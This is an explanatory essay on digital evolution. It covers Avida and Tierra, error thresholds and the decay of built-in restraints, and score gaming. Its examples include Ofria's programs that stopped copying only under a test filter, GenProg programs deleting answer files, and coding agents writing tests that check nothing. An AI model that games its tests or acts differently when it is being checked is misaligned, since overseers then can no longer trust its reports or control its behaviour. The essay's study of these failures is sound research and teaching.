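The EQU-only populations failed even though they tested more genomes, about 21 million different ones each, against 12 million with all nine rewards. They also had smaller genomes and faster generations. But a program that evolved NAND or AND in these populations gained no advantage, so selection did not preserve the code for later use. Fifty failures don't rule out a success rate of a few per cent, or success in a much longer run, but they do show that EQU was out of practical reach under a rule that rewarded nothing else.

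No single stepping stone was essential. EQU evolved at least once in each of the 36 settings, and the drop from 46% to 34% is small enough that chance could explain it. In these experiments, withdrawing the reward for one precursor would have done little to prevent EQU from evolving, because evolution had other routes to it.

Lenski and colleagues anticipate the complaint that they "stacked the deck" by studying a function built from parts that were also useful. They reply that evolutionary theory requires this. That is a good defence of the experiment as a test of Darwin's idea. But the complaint is still partly fair when the question is what a simple rule can do, because the list of rewards already contains a good deal of information about how to reach EQU. In the population the researchers studied most closely, the first program to perform EQU needed 35 instructions for it, and 22 of those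 also served simpler functions.

Rewarding near misses is not a substitute for rewarding simpler tasks. Cicala and colleagues tested this in their system of 32-byte programs by giving an entire population a single polynomial and rewarding programs for how close their answers came to the correct numbers. The populations did no better than with an all-or-nothing reward, even though each was 32 times as large as a single grid in the linked system. These isolated populations solved at most 15 of the 32 tasks, all among the simplest. A program that always outputs 40 is close when the answer is 41, but it contains none of the code needed to compute 41.

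Cicala and colleagues trained a population on one intermediate task after another. For quadratic and cubic polynomials, retracing the path that solutions had commonly taken between the linked grids worked better than ordering the tasks from easy to hard.

### Harmful mutations that paid off

Because Avida can record every birth, Lenski and colleagues could trace the line of descent from the ancestor to the first EQU program in the population they studied closely. The line had 111 steps, each an offspring that differed genetically from its parent. Forty-five of the steps raised fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 lowered it. Most of the harmful steps lowered fitness by less than 3%, but two cut it by more than half.

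One of those two came at step 110, immediately before EQU appeared, and destroyed the program's ability to perform NAND. Only two programs ever carried this damaged genome, but one further mutation turned it into a genome that performed EQU and no longer performed AND. Under the published reward values, gaining EQU and losing AND made the new program eight times as fast as its damaged parent and four times as fast as its grandparent.

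To test whether the two mutations had come together by coincidence, the researchers reversed the mutation from step 110 in the first EQU program. EQU disappeared, so the harmful mutation had been necessary in that genome. In five of the 23 successful populations, the step just before EQU was harmful, and in three of those five, EQU depended on it.

With only three cases out of 23, such mutations might not matter much. Covert, Lenski and colleagues (2013), in *Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones*, therefore ran populations in which the software replaced every harmful mutation with a neutral or beneficial one. In the long run, ordinary populations reached much higher fitness than these protected ones. Covert reports on his blog that in 50 ordinary populations over 45,000 generations, only 36 harmful mutations later became part of a net gain, and only 11 of those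 were necessary for the population's further evolution. Such mutations are very rare, but without them a population could stall for a long time.

A population can also become more likely to evolve a new ability while its scores stay flat. *Identifying potentiating events in evolutionary search using replay experiments* (Ferguson and Lalejini, 2026) describes how to measure this. The experimenter saves a population at intervals, restarts evolution many times from each saved point with fresh random numbers, and counts how many restarts succeed. In the paper's example of an evolving population of problem-solvers, the chance of eventual success sometimes rose without a matching rise in fitness.

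### The same reward, many methods

Avida checks only a program's output, not how the program computed it. Ofria and Wilke report that all 23 populations found different ways of computing EQU, using from 17 to 43 instructions, with a median of 28. The figure of 17 is an undercount, because the researchers disabled instructions one at a time and so missed some that had backups. That program therefore didn't necessarily use fewer instructions than the best human effort.

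Evolved programs can do things their designers thought impossible. Lehman and colleagues describe programs that were rewarded for following a trail of nutrients and penalised for stepping off it. The programs could sense food and turns but not the end of the trail, so the experimenters expected even the best of them to take one step too many. In one run, a program evolved a step counter and stopped exactly at the end. It would presumably have stopped in the wrong place on a longer trail, but the reward did not penalise that.

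A method is more likely to evolve when many genomes produce it. Lehman and colleagues also describe an experiment by Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici in which two-wheeled robots had to drive towards a light. The textbook solution is to steer gently left and right, which needs a delicate balance. Many of the evolved robots spun their way to the light instead, because a very large share of possible settings produces useful spinning. Spinning also coped better with high speeds and with differences between individual robots. Other unforeseen methods are less welcome. In one Avida experiment, programs evolved to stop copying whenever Ofria tested them.

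### Does a simple rule produce only simple behaviour?

A list of nine rewards is a simple rule by most standards, but it led to programs that performed EQU using a couple of dozen instructions, almost all of which were necessary. So a simple rule can produce complex behaviour. Rewarding EQU alone is an even simpler rule, but it produced no programs that could perform EQU. The outcome depended on whether the rule rewarded something at each stage on the way to EQU.

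The outcome also depends on what the programs can do to one another. According to *Selective pressures on genomes in molecular evolution*, Avida programs that received no rewards for computation developed no genes beyond those for replication. Tierra's programs also competed only to copy themselves, yet they evolved parasites and cheaters, probably because Tierra let programs execute each other's code.

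The starting genome matters too, because a reward for complex behaviour has little effect on programs with no room for it. LaBar and Adami (2016), in *Different Evolutionary Paths to Complexity for Small and Large Populations*, also rewarded logic functions in Avida, but started with a 15-instruction program that had no blank instructions. After 250,000 generations, populations of 1,000 or 10,000 had evolved a median of one function, and most of the smaller sizes had a median of none. Populations of ten had the highest median, four functions, although 47 of the 100 populations of that size died out. Programs with longer genomes tended to perform more functions, and when the researchers made mutation insert blank instructions, populations of every size evolved more functions.

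Another objection concerns the size of the rewards. *The effects of low-impact mutations in digital organisms* reports that under Avida's default settings fitness rises about 20 million-fold in 10,000 generations, roughly seven orders of magnitude more than in experiments with living things. In its experiments with smaller effects, selection could not act on mutations that changed fitness by less than about 7.5 to 10%. John Sanford, who co-wrote the paper, opposes mainstream evolutionary theory, and its wider conclusions about biology call for caution. But its point about the rewards is sound, and anyone can check it against Avida's list of rewards. Lenski and colleagues showed what selection can build when each step at least doubles a program's speed, and it may build less when the rewards are smaller.

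Populations can also evolve traits that are not directly rewarded. In *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change*, Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues (2024) found that self-replicating programs in changing environments became better at adapting. This was partly because their genomes changed in ways that made different mutations available, helping them readapt quickly to conditions their ancestors had met.

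This complexity doesn't give the programs a goal. A program that performs EQU executes the same instructions whether or not anyone rewards the result. EQU lasted in the 2003 experiment because the experimenters rewarded it. If they had stopped, selection would probably have sped up its loss in most of the 23 populations. In 20 of them, the mutation that produced EQU would have been harmful to the program without the reward, because it damaged other functions or slowed copying.

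## Mutation, chance and how long an inherited instruction lasts

A built-in instruction that restrains a program usually brings no reward like the one that preserved EQU, and it may slow the program down. How long it lasts depends on how often copying errors occur and on what happens to the programs that lose it. At one error per 1,000 instructions copied, a short restraint that has no effect on copying will be gone from nearly every lineage within about 500 generations. If programs cannot reproduce without the restraint, it can last as long as the population does.

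### The chance of an exact copy

Suppose a copier gets each instruction wrong with probability μ, independently of the others. It gets one instruction right with probability 1 − μ, two with probability (1 − μ)<sup>2</sup>, and all L instructions of a program with probability

Q = (1 − μ)<sup>L</sup>

For small μ this is close to e<sup>−μL</sup>, so fidelity depends on μL, the average number of errors per copy. Adami (1995), in *Learning and complexity in genetic auto-adaptive systems*, ran Tierra with one copying error per 1,000 instructions and an ancestor of 82 instructions. By the formula, about 92% of the ancestor's copies had no copying errors.

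### The error threshold

Suppose one variant leaves σ copies for every copy an average competitor leaves, and only a fraction Q of its copies are exact. Each generation, its numbers change by a factor of σQ relative to its competitors. The variant persists if σQ is greater than 1, but if σQ is less than 1, mutation destroys it faster than selection can multiply it, even if it is the best copier in the population.

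The error threshold, which Manfred Eigen described in 1971 while studying self-replicating molecules, limits how much information a genome can hold at a given mutation rate. The longest genome that selection can maintain is roughly ln σ / μ, where σ is how many times faster a variant copies itself than its competitors and μ is the mutation rate per instruction. With μ = 0.001, a variant that copies itself twice as fast as its competitors can have at most about 693 instructions that all have to be right.

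| Instructions that must be right | Chance of an exact copy (μ = 0.001) | Smallest σ that lets the variant persist |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.0% | 1.01 |
| 82 | 92.1% | 1.09 |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 2.72 |
| 10,000 | 0.0045% | about 22,000 |

Schuster, in *The Mathematics of Darwinian Systems*, compares the formula with a full calculation for genomes of 20 binary digits and σ = 2. The formula gives a threshold error rate of 0.0347 per digit. In the full calculation, the population becomes a nearly even mixture of all possible sequences at an error rate of about 0.035.

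That example assumes that one sequence copies itself faster than all the others and that the others are equally fit. Schuster finds no sharp threshold when fitness falls off gradually with distance from the best sequence. Wilke raises a stronger objection in *Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics*, citing a proof that Eigen's threshold exists only if no mutation is lethal, because dead mutants can't crowd out the variant they came from. Many mutations in a program's copying code are lethal, so the threshold is a poor guide to the loss of the ability to copy. It is a much better guide to the loss of a restraint, since a program that loses one can usually still copy itself and compete.

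Lethal mutations can leave too few offspring able to reproduce. The population then shrinks and may die out, which biologists call mutational meltdown. Tierra also mutates programs while they sit in memory, so slow copiers are more likely to mutate before they finish. Adami calculated that a population survives only if a typical program can produce a copy before it mutates. At the highest mutation rates he tried, populations stopped reproducing.

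### Loss by chance

If losing an instruction makes no difference to copying, the instruction's fate depends only on mutation and genetic drift. Consider a memory that always holds N programs, each with a single parent and all equally good at copying themselves. Some leave no offspring by chance, so their lineages end. Eventually every program in memory descends from one of the original N, and each of those had a 1/N chance of being that ancestor. A new neutral mutation starts in one program, so its chance of spreading to the whole population (fixation) is also 1/N.

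In a larger population, each neutral mutation is less likely to become fixed, but more mutations occur. If a neutral mutation disables the instruction in a fraction u of copies, N programs produce about Nu such mutants per generation, and each has a 1/N chance of fixation. The two effects cancel, so neutral losses become fixed at a rate of u per generation regardless of population size. Tenaillon, Barrick and colleagues sequenced bacteria sampled over 50,000 generations from 12 laboratory populations of *Escherichia coli*. In the populations that kept their original mutation rate, neutral mutations accumulated at a constant rate, as expected from this calculation.

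Population size affects how evenly the loss occurs. Among several thousand programs, the share that still has the instruction falls smoothly. Among 32, often either all of them have it or none do, and when it disappears depends largely on chance. The average share is the same in both cases, so a designer can't protect a neutral instruction by running more copies of the program.

### A restraint of ten instructions

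Suppose ten instructions stop a program from opening files outside its own folder, and each instruction mutates with probability μ = 0.001 per copy. For simplicity, assume that a change to any of the ten disables the restraint, that no later mutation repairs it, and that mutations elsewhere affect programs with and without the restraint equally. A copy of a restrained program then keeps the restraint with probability 0.999<sup>10</sup>, or 0.990, so about 1% of such copies lack it.

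In the first case, the other folders contain nothing that affects copying, and the check takes negligible time. After t generations, a line of descent still has the restraint with probability 0.990<sup>t</sup>. This probability falls to one half when t is ln 2 / 0.01, or about 69 generations. After 460 generations, only about 1% of lineages still have the restraint. At one generation an hour, half of the lineages lose it in just under three days. If only half of the possible changes disabled the restraint, these times would double.

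In the second case, a program without the restraint leaves 5% more copies, perhaps because it skips the check. Suppose such programs start at 1% of the population, the share that mutation produces in one generation. They reach half the population when the ratio of unrestrained to restrained programs has grown from 1:99 to 1:1, a factor of 99. At 5% per generation this takes ln 99 / ln 1.05, or about 94 generations. The continuous version of the equation, which Wilke gives, yields 92. Both figures ignore further mutation, which disables the restraint in another 1% of copies every generation. When it is included, unrestrained programs make up half the population after only about 32 generations.

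An advantage of 5% is plausible, because removing ten unneeded instructions from Ray's first Tierra program would have saved 100 of its 839 steps and made it about 14% faster.

In the third case, a program without the restraint cannot reproduce, either because the system does not run it or because the ten instructions are also needed for copying. About 1% of newborns in each generation lack the restraint and leave no descendants, so every surviving lineage keeps it indefinitely.

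A restraint can also help its carriers a little without being essential, and the error threshold gives the minimum help it needs to persist. With Q at 0.990, carriers must leave at least 1.01 copies for every copy left by a program without the restraint. If they leave fewer, the restraint eventually disappears even though it is useful. If they leave 1.05, mutation and selection balance when about 79% of newborns have the restraint. In a small population, chance could eliminate even a useful restraint.

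So selection has to favour the restraint more strongly than mutation erodes it. To keep all the programs restrained, not just most, a designer has to make losing the restraint fatal or nearly so.

### Robust copiers against fast ones

Fast copiers do not always win, because a program's success also depends on how well its mutated offspring can copy themselves. Claus Wilke, Christoph Adami and three colleagues tested this in *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates* (2001). They used each of 40 ancestors to start two Avida populations, one with four times the mutation rate of the other, and let them evolve for 1,000 generations.

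Wilke and Adami (2003), in *Evolution of mutational robustness*, report that in 12 of the 40 pairs, the program that came to dominate at the low mutation rate copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart. In two of those pairs it was more than ten times as fast. They then had the two programs in each of the 12 pairs compete at a range of mutation rates. The faster program won every contest at low rates, but at high rates the slower one drove it to extinction in all 12 pairs.

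The researchers call this "survival of the flattest". On a map where height stands for fitness and neighbouring programs differ by one mutation, the fast strain sits on a high, narrow peak, where most mutations sharply reduce fitness. The slow strain sits on a lower but broader peak, so most of its mutants are nearly as fit as their parents. In a simple model, a strain's growth rate is again σQ, but Q now includes inexact copies that still work. Suppose strain A copies itself 10% faster than strain B, and mutations are fatal to A 40% of the time and to B 20% of the time. With U mutations per copy on average, A grows at 1.1 × e<sup>−0.4U</sup> and B at e<sup>−0.2U</sup>. B overtakes A once U exceeds ln 1.1 / 0.2, or about 0.48.

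A population can die out even on a very high fitness peak if the peak is too steep. In the model in *Mathematical description of continuous time and space replicator-mutator equations* (2024), the growth rate is the height of the peak minus a penalty that increases with the size of mutations and the steepness of the peak.

Comas, Moya and González-Candelas, in *Validating viral quasispecies with digital organisms*, repeated the contests and confirmed that slower strains win at high mutation rates, even in populations of only 250. The exact rate at which they begin to win is less certain. In the original experiment, it ranged from 0.88 to 3.66 mutations per genome, with an average of about 1.4. When Comas and colleagues randomised the starting priorities that the software assigns to programs, the average rose to about 2.0, and one of the 12 pairs showed no clear pattern.

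Evidence from outside computers came later. Wilke wrote in 2005 that no experiment had clearly shown such effects in viruses. *Regular neutral networks outperform robust ones* (2012) cites a 2006 paper by Codoñer and colleagues that reports experimental confirmation in subviral pathogens, which are infectious agents simpler than viruses.

The slow strains in the 2001 experiment won only because their mutated descendants could still copy themselves well. Caltech's announcement calls these programs "unselfish", but their success doesn't show that high mutation rates favour restraint. Selection for robustness protects whatever contributes to copying. A restraint that contributes nothing to copying gets no such protection, and is lost faster when mutation rates are high. In a program of 100 instructions with one mutation per copy on average, μ is 0.01, and half the lineages lose a neutral ten-instruction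 restraint in about seven generations.

Selection for robustness might also weaken a restraint that a designer has tied to the copying code. *Evolution of robustness in digital organisms* (2004) reports that programs under heavy mutation evolve until their instructions depend on one another as little as possible, often losing some speed. The experiment didn't test restraints. But if a program can't copy itself without its restraint, every mutation that breaks the restraint is fatal, so a variant that could copy itself without the restraint would lose fewer offspring.

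### Exact copying and error checks

Ordinary computers copy files almost perfectly, so errors in a program's code need not accumulate as they do in DNA. LaBar and colleagues point out that even the best enzymes for copying genetic material sometimes make errors, whereas many Avida programs can copy themselves perfectly every time once the experimenter sets the mutation rate to zero. The half-life of a neutral restraint is inversely proportional to the error rate. At one error per million instructions, the ten-instruction restraint has a half-life of about 69,000 generations instead of 69.

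Redundancy helps too. Suppose the system keeps three copies of every instruction and uses the majority reading whenever it makes an offspring. An error then gets through only if at least two of the three copies are wrong, which has a probability of about 3μ<sup>2</sup>, or three in a million when μ is 0.001. The half-life of the restraint rises to about 23,000 generations, provided that the errors are independent and the voting mechanism itself doesn't mutate.

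That last condition applies to every error check. A program might compute a checksum, a short number derived from its code, and discard any offspring whose checksum differs. If the checking code is part of the genome, mutation can break it too. A program with a broken check still copies itself, probably a little faster, and passes on later errors that the check would have stopped. If the surrounding system holds the approved checksum and runs only programs that match it, losing the restraint is fatal, as in the third case above. This protects the restraint only where that system controls what runs.

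Even when the copying mechanism is perfect, a program's own instructions can cause it to miscopy itself, as happened with Avida's proto-replicators. LaBar, Hintze and Adami (2016), in *Evolvability Tradeoffs in Emergent Digital Replicators*, trace many such errors to copying that starts in the wrong place and leaves one or two blank instructions at the front of the offspring. A person writing a replicator would normally avoid this fault, but a later mutation could introduce it.

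None of these remedies helps much when someone wants the programs to change. A checksum over the whole genome, for example, would reject useful changes along with harmful ones. Genetic algorithms and Avida alter copies by design, and an agent built on a language model may rewrite its own prompts or tools. When Adami rewarded Tierra programs for addition at eight different mutation rates, those at very low rates learned to add late or not at all, and with no mutation there would have been nothing to select.

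The designer could lock only the ten instructions of the restraint and let everything else vary. Every descendant would then inherit them exactly, but might never execute them. A program that jumps over code it doesn't need for copying finishes sooner, so selection favours the jump. Adami anticipated this problem in Tierra. To avoid losing the part of the genome where arithmetic could evolve, he gave programs more processor time if they executed a larger share of their code. That share rose from 54% in the ancestor to nearly 100% as the programs evolved.

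Adami's reward reduces the advantage of skipping code, but it doesn't ensure that the code still does its job. A program could execute all ten instructions of the file check and then ignore the answer. Even an intact check can fail if its surroundings change, for instance when someone moves sensitive files into the folder the program is allowed to open. To catch these failures, the system would have to test what each new program does as well as compare its code, and it would catch only the failures that occur in the situations it tests.

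## Scores that reward something other than what was wanted

If a system copies only the programs that pass a test, the test is part of the selection rule. Selection then favours whatever passes, which may differ from what the designer wanted. Score gaming means raising the score without achieving what the designer meant the score to measure. It can happen even when the copying works perfectly and nobody has tampered with the test.

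The general problem is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), he observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) quotes the better-known version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Lehman and colleagues apply the law to fitness functions. They think the most common surprise in digital evolution is probably selection for something other than what the researcher intended.

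### How quality can fall while the score rises

George Price, a former chemist and science journalist who took up evolutionary theory, published an equation around 1970 that shows how this happens. Let w be a program's fitness and z any trait that someone can express as a number. The selection part of the equation is

change in mean trait = Cov(w, z) / mean w

The covariance of w and z, Cov(w, z), is the mean of their product minus the product of their means. It is positive if programs with more of the trait tend to leave more copies, and negative if they tend to leave fewer.

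Frank (2012) derives this formula in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*. If programs of one type make up a share q of the population, their descendants make up q × w / mean w of the next generation. Their share therefore changes by q × (w / mean w − 1). Multiplying each type's change by its trait value and adding the results gives the formula.

Suppose a population contains equal numbers of two programs. Program A has a quality of 6 and does no gaming, so it scores 6. Program B has a quality of 4, but gaming adds 4 points, so it scores 8. If the system copies programs in proportion to their scores, w is the score, and its mean is 7.

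| Trait | A | B | Mean before | Cov(w, z) | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 6 | 4 | 5 | −1 | 4.86 |
| Gaming | 0 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2.29 |
| Score | 6 | 8 | 7 | 1 | 7.14 |

After one generation, B makes up 8/14 of the population, or 57%. The mean score has risen from 7 to about 7.14, which would look like progress to an experimenter who checked only the score, but mean quality has fallen from 5 to about 4.86.

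When copies are proportional to score, selection can never lower the mean score, because the covariance of the score with itself is its variance, which is never negative. Quality has no such guarantee. Since the score is quality plus gaming, the covariance of score with quality has two parts:

Cov(score, quality) = Var(quality) + Cov(quality, gaming)

In the example, the variance of quality is 1 and the covariance of quality with gaming is −2, which sum to −1. So average quality falls only if the worse programs game more, by enough to outweigh the differences in quality. If B had gained only 1 point from gaming, it would have scored 5 and declined relative to A. If every program gained the same amount from gaming, selection would still improve quality, but more slowly, because the mean score would be higher.

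Programs that game their score are often also of poor quality. Instructions that a program uses for gaming can't be used for the real task, and Lehman and colleagues note that exploiting a loophole is often simpler than achieving the result the researcher wanted.

If both programs keep their scores and copy themselves exactly, the ratio of B to A grows by a third each generation. After ten generations, B makes up 95% of the population, the mean score is 7.89 and mean quality is 4.11. If the system instead uses truncation selection and copies only the better-scoring half, B fills the whole next generation. Selection then has no variation to act on until a mutation supplies some.

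These projections depend on assumptions about scores and copying, which the Price equation can't supply because it is true of any population by definition. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, argues that the equation is useful for defining selection, not for predicting its results. Critics have compared it to the footballer's advice that to win you must score more goals than the other team, and Gardner replies that a child learning football needs to know this. Designers could also use the equation as a check, by measuring the true quality of a sample of programs and calculating its covariance with the number of copies they leave. A negative covariance would show that selection was working against quality, even while scores were rising.

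The full equation has a second term, the average difference between parents and their offspring, weighted by the parents' fitness. Selection can act on this term too. Lehman and colleagues report that in early experiments on evolving computer programs, the programs kept growing until testing them became very slow. Most of the added code did nothing, but it made mutation and recombination less likely to hit the working code, so the offspring of bloated programs more often kept their parents' scores. In another experiment, the population could evolve its own mutation rate, and the rate fell to zero. This protected the next generation from harmful mutations but ended further improvement.

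### When more selection makes the result worse

Manheim and Garrabrant divide Goodhart's law into four kinds of failure, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises. In the mildest, regressional failure, the score is an imperfect guide to quality, so the top scorer is usually not the best candidate. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. In an extremal failure, score and quality are correlated over the ordinary range but not beyond it.

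A causal failure occurs when score and quality are correlated but raising the score does not raise quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example in which long answers to questions tend to be better because they are more informative, but selecting for length produces longer answers that are no better. In an adversarial failure, something actively manipulates the score. These categories are still applied to current coding agents. According to *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026), some of these agents write tests that run every line of a program without checking its logic.

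The severity of the failure depends on how large the errors in the score can be. *On Goodhart's law* treats the score as quality plus an error. If the errors follow a bell curve, Goodhart's law is very weak. If very large errors are rare but more common than equally large differences in quality, higher scores can go with lower quality among the top scorers. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), as extreme errors become more common, further selection on the score first becomes useless and then harmful.

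Suppose a designer tests random candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. The candidates' quality is spread evenly between 0 and 10, and a candidate's score normally equals its quality. However, one candidate in 1,000 has a trick that earns it 1,000 points whatever its quality.

| Candidates tested | Chance that the winner uses the trick | Winner's average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 9.1 |
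| 100 | 10% | 9.4 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 6.8 |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 5.0 |

Testing 100 candidates gives a slightly better result than testing 10, but testing 10,000 gives a result no better than picking one at random. A genetic algorithm with a population of 100 tests 10,000 candidates in 100 generations. These candidates aren't independent draws, so the figures don't carry over exactly. A genetic algorithm has the further problem that a candidate with the trick passes it on to its offspring.

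Selection on an imperfect score does not always end badly. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) includes a case in which the score stays informative no matter how strongly it is selected on, and the goal rises to its maximum. It is hard to tell in advance whether a particular score will behave this way, as several people who evolved simulated animals found.

### Creatures that fell instead of walking

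In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, with small neural networks to move their joints. Lehman and colleagues report that when he first tried to evolve walking, he scored each creature by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. He hoped for limbs or snake-like movement, but tall, rigid creatures evolved that fell over. Some somersaulted as they landed, which carried them further.

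A tall body starts with a lot of potential energy, which turns into speed as the body falls. Sims fixed this by letting each creature use up this energy and settle before he began measuring its movement, so he didn't need to change the formula for speed.

Other creatures exploited errors in the simulated physics. When Sims scored swimming, some creatures twitched small body parts so quickly that errors built up in the simulator's step-by-step approximation of their motion, pushing them through the water at impossible speeds. When he scored jumping, some threw themselves into the air by knocking the corners of two body parts together. After he corrected both errors, the creatures evolved realistic ways of moving. Some of the outtakes survive in a video, which Sims describes in *Evolved Virtual Creatures* as showing "unexpected methods of cheating".

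Peter Krcah later bred creatures for jumping and had to change his score as well. His first score was the greatest height a creature's centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm off the ground. But some produced tall towers that never moved and whose centre of gravity was high from the start.

Krcah then measured how high the block that started lowest rose off the ground. A tower that stands still scores almost nothing. Some of the new scores were nearly ten times as high as before, and they came from creatures with a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. Such a creature kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, and the foot swung high into the air as the creature turned over.

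Lehman and colleagues don't report a later fix for these somersaulting creatures. Krcah could have measured the height of a creature's lowest block at each moment, which would have ruled out both the towers and the somersaults. But creatures that exploited the collision error, as some of Sims's did, would have scored very well on this measure.

### Repairs that passed the tests

GenProg repairs faulty software by evolution. A person writes a set of tests, and the more tests a candidate program passes, the more offspring it is likely to have. When researchers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program, they tested whether the numbers in its output were in order. The program that evolved always returned an empty list, which passed because it contained nothing out of order. It would have failed a test of whether the output contained the same numbers as the input.

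In another experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched a correct answer stored in a text file. After several generations, many programs got perfect scores at once, although they were plainly still broken. One program had deleted the answer files when it ran. With the files missing, the test gave full marks to that program and all the others.

The empty list passed because of a gap in what the tests checked, whereas deleting the files broke the test itself. The deletion also left selection unable to favor a working repair over a broken one, because the covariance between score and quality is zero when every program has the same score. It was possible only because the programs had permission to change the files. The same mutation would have gained nothing if the programs could only read the files, or if the answers had been on another machine.

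In a third project, the researchers limited each program's processor time to stop runaway computations. Some programs then evolved to sleep forever, which uses no processor time. In all these projects, the researchers eventually got working repairs by improving the fitness function or forbidding certain behaviour.

Lehman and colleagues give several more cases, some caused by the score and others by errors in the simulation.

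| What the researchers wanted | What evolved | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Neural networks that learn which items are food and which are poison | Networks that ignored the items and alternated between eating and not eating, because food and poison always alternated | The researchers randomised the order |
| A new low-energy arrangement of carbon atoms | All the atoms at the same point in space | The physicists corrected their model, got another impossible result and ended the collaboration |
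| Soft robots that move quickly | Bodies of only a few cells, which led the simulator to use coarse time steps. The robots sank into the ground between steps, and the force that pushed them out shook them along | The researchers increased damping and the minimum body size, and changed how the simulator set its time steps |
| Video-game robots that find their way round walls | A wiggle that let them walk up the walls | The developers fixed an error in the game engine |

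### Ofria's filter

Ofria had a similar problem in Avida while studying how well programs withstand high mutation rates. He wanted to study this robustness separately from the rewards for tasks, so he tried to stop programs from evolving to copy themselves faster.

Each time a program mutated, the system paused and ran the mutant alone in a separate test environment to measure how fast it copied itself. The system deleted mutants that copied themselves faster than their parents and kept the rest in the population. Discover magazine described this filter in 2005, thirteen years before the collection by Lehman and colleagues gave a full account.

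For a while, copying rates stayed the same, as Ofria expected. Then they began to rise again. He discovered that the test environment always gave the programs the same input numbers. Some programs had evolved to stop copying when they received those numbers, so the filter measured no copying and let them through. Back in the population, where the inputs were different, they copied faster than their ancestors.

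Without the filter, stopping for particular inputs would have given no advantage. The filter deleted every mutant that copied faster in both environments, so a mutant could gain by copying faster only if it did not do so during the test. Ofria meant to remove fast copiers, but his system removed only programs that copied fast during the test. Lehman and colleagues compare the programs to animals playing dead in front of a predator, but a program can behave this way without having a goal. It only has to respond differently to different inputs, as did the programs of Cicala and colleagues that stopped early only during a test.

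Ofria then gave the test environment random inputs, drawn in the same way as those in the population. This helped, but copying rates still kept improving. With random inputs, a program could evolve to perform a rewarded task only some of the time. Suppose a task doubles copying speed and a mutant performs it half the time. The mutant has an even chance of not performing the task during its test and so surviving. If it survives, it copies itself 1.5 times as fast as its parent on average. Its exact copies inherit this advantage without being tested, because the system tests only mutants.

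Ofria eventually stopped relying on a separate test. He tracked copying rates down each line of descent and had the system delete any running program that would otherwise have copied itself faster than its ancestors. This worked because he was now measuring the copying he wanted to limit, where it happened. It also required a full record of ancestry and the power to delete any program immediately. Ofria had both because every program ran inside Avida, but someone trying to control programs that copy themselves across other people's computers might have neither.

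### What the collection can establish

Lehman and colleagues used digital evolution mailing lists to ask for stories, and chose 32 of the 90 submissions for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. They chose stories in which something surprising happened and have no count of the runs in which nothing did, so the collection can't be used to estimate how often score gaming occurs. Many of the 32 stories describe legitimate solutions that went beyond what the researchers expected, or parallels with biology, rather than failures.

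"The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution" concludes that surprises are common in digital evolution. This is plausible, since its stories come from more than 50 researchers working on very different problems. But the evidence is mostly the researchers' own experience, and the paper suggests a survey to measure how often surprises happen.

Published papers probably underreport faulty scores, because researchers usually correct the score, repeat the experiment and report only the final version. Lehman and colleagues say that reviewers often punish papers that depart from this convention.

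The researchers found and repaired most of the failures in the collection, although some repairs took more than one attempt. This is only partly reassuring, because the collection can include only failures that someone noticed. In several cases, people could spot the problem from an unusually large rise in the score. Krcah's jumpers improved almost tenfold, and many broken programs suddenly had perfect scores. A trick that raised a score by 5% could easily have been mistaken for progress.

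Sometimes only an expert could see that a high-scoring result was wrong. Marc Schoenauer and colleagues used evolution to work out the structure of underground rock from the echoes of controlled explosions. They rated each candidate with a standard measure from geology, and some scored very well. But an expert saw in them chaotic piles of angular rocks that nobody with even a little experience of seismic data would have accepted.

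The collection is good evidence that score gaming can happen in many kinds of system without the programs intending it. It is weak evidence of how often this happens, and even weaker evidence of how often it goes unnoticed.

### When a harmless failure would matter

Almost all of these failures did no more than waste the researchers' time. Whether the same failure would do harm in use depends partly on what people do with the result. For example, one project evolved a lens system that met the formal specification and performed twice as well as the best designs from an earlier study, but nobody would have tried to build it because one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick.

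In 1997, Robert Feldt used evolution to design software for stopping aircraft as they land on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software controls the pressure on the drums. A good score required low stress on the aircraft, the cable and the pilot. Feldt expected the problem to be difficult, but almost perfect solutions appeared nearly at once, even for heavy bombers.

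These solutions produced forces too large for the simulator to store. The value rolled over to zero, like an old car's mileage counter after its highest reading, so the simulator recorded no force and gave a perfect score. On a real carrier, the same software could have torn the aircraft apart. Feldt found the error because he distrusted results that good, and no one installed the software.

A test on real equipment, or in a second simulator without the same error, would have exposed this fault. Independent tests are most useful when nobody has used them to choose the design. If developers rerun evolution until a design passes the second test, that test becomes part of the selection rule, and programs can evolve to exploit its weaknesses. Even a good test may not cover the conditions in which people will use the system. *On Goodhart's law* argues that testing before deployment can miss effects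 that appear only afterwards.

A design can also succeed in the laboratory and fail elsewhere. Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a reconfigurable chip to tell a high-frequency signal from a lower one. After 5,000 generations it did so perfectly, but only at the laboratory's temperature, and it relied on manufacturing quirks of that particular chip. Every test used the same chip in the same room, so a circuit that would also work elsewhere scored no higher. A safety device that used this circuit might have passed its first inspection and later failed in cold weather.

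Lehman and colleagues recommend careful supervision for safety-critical uses. They advise researchers to assume their fitness functions have faults, look for loopholes as an opponent would, and watch what evolved designs do instead of relying on their scores.

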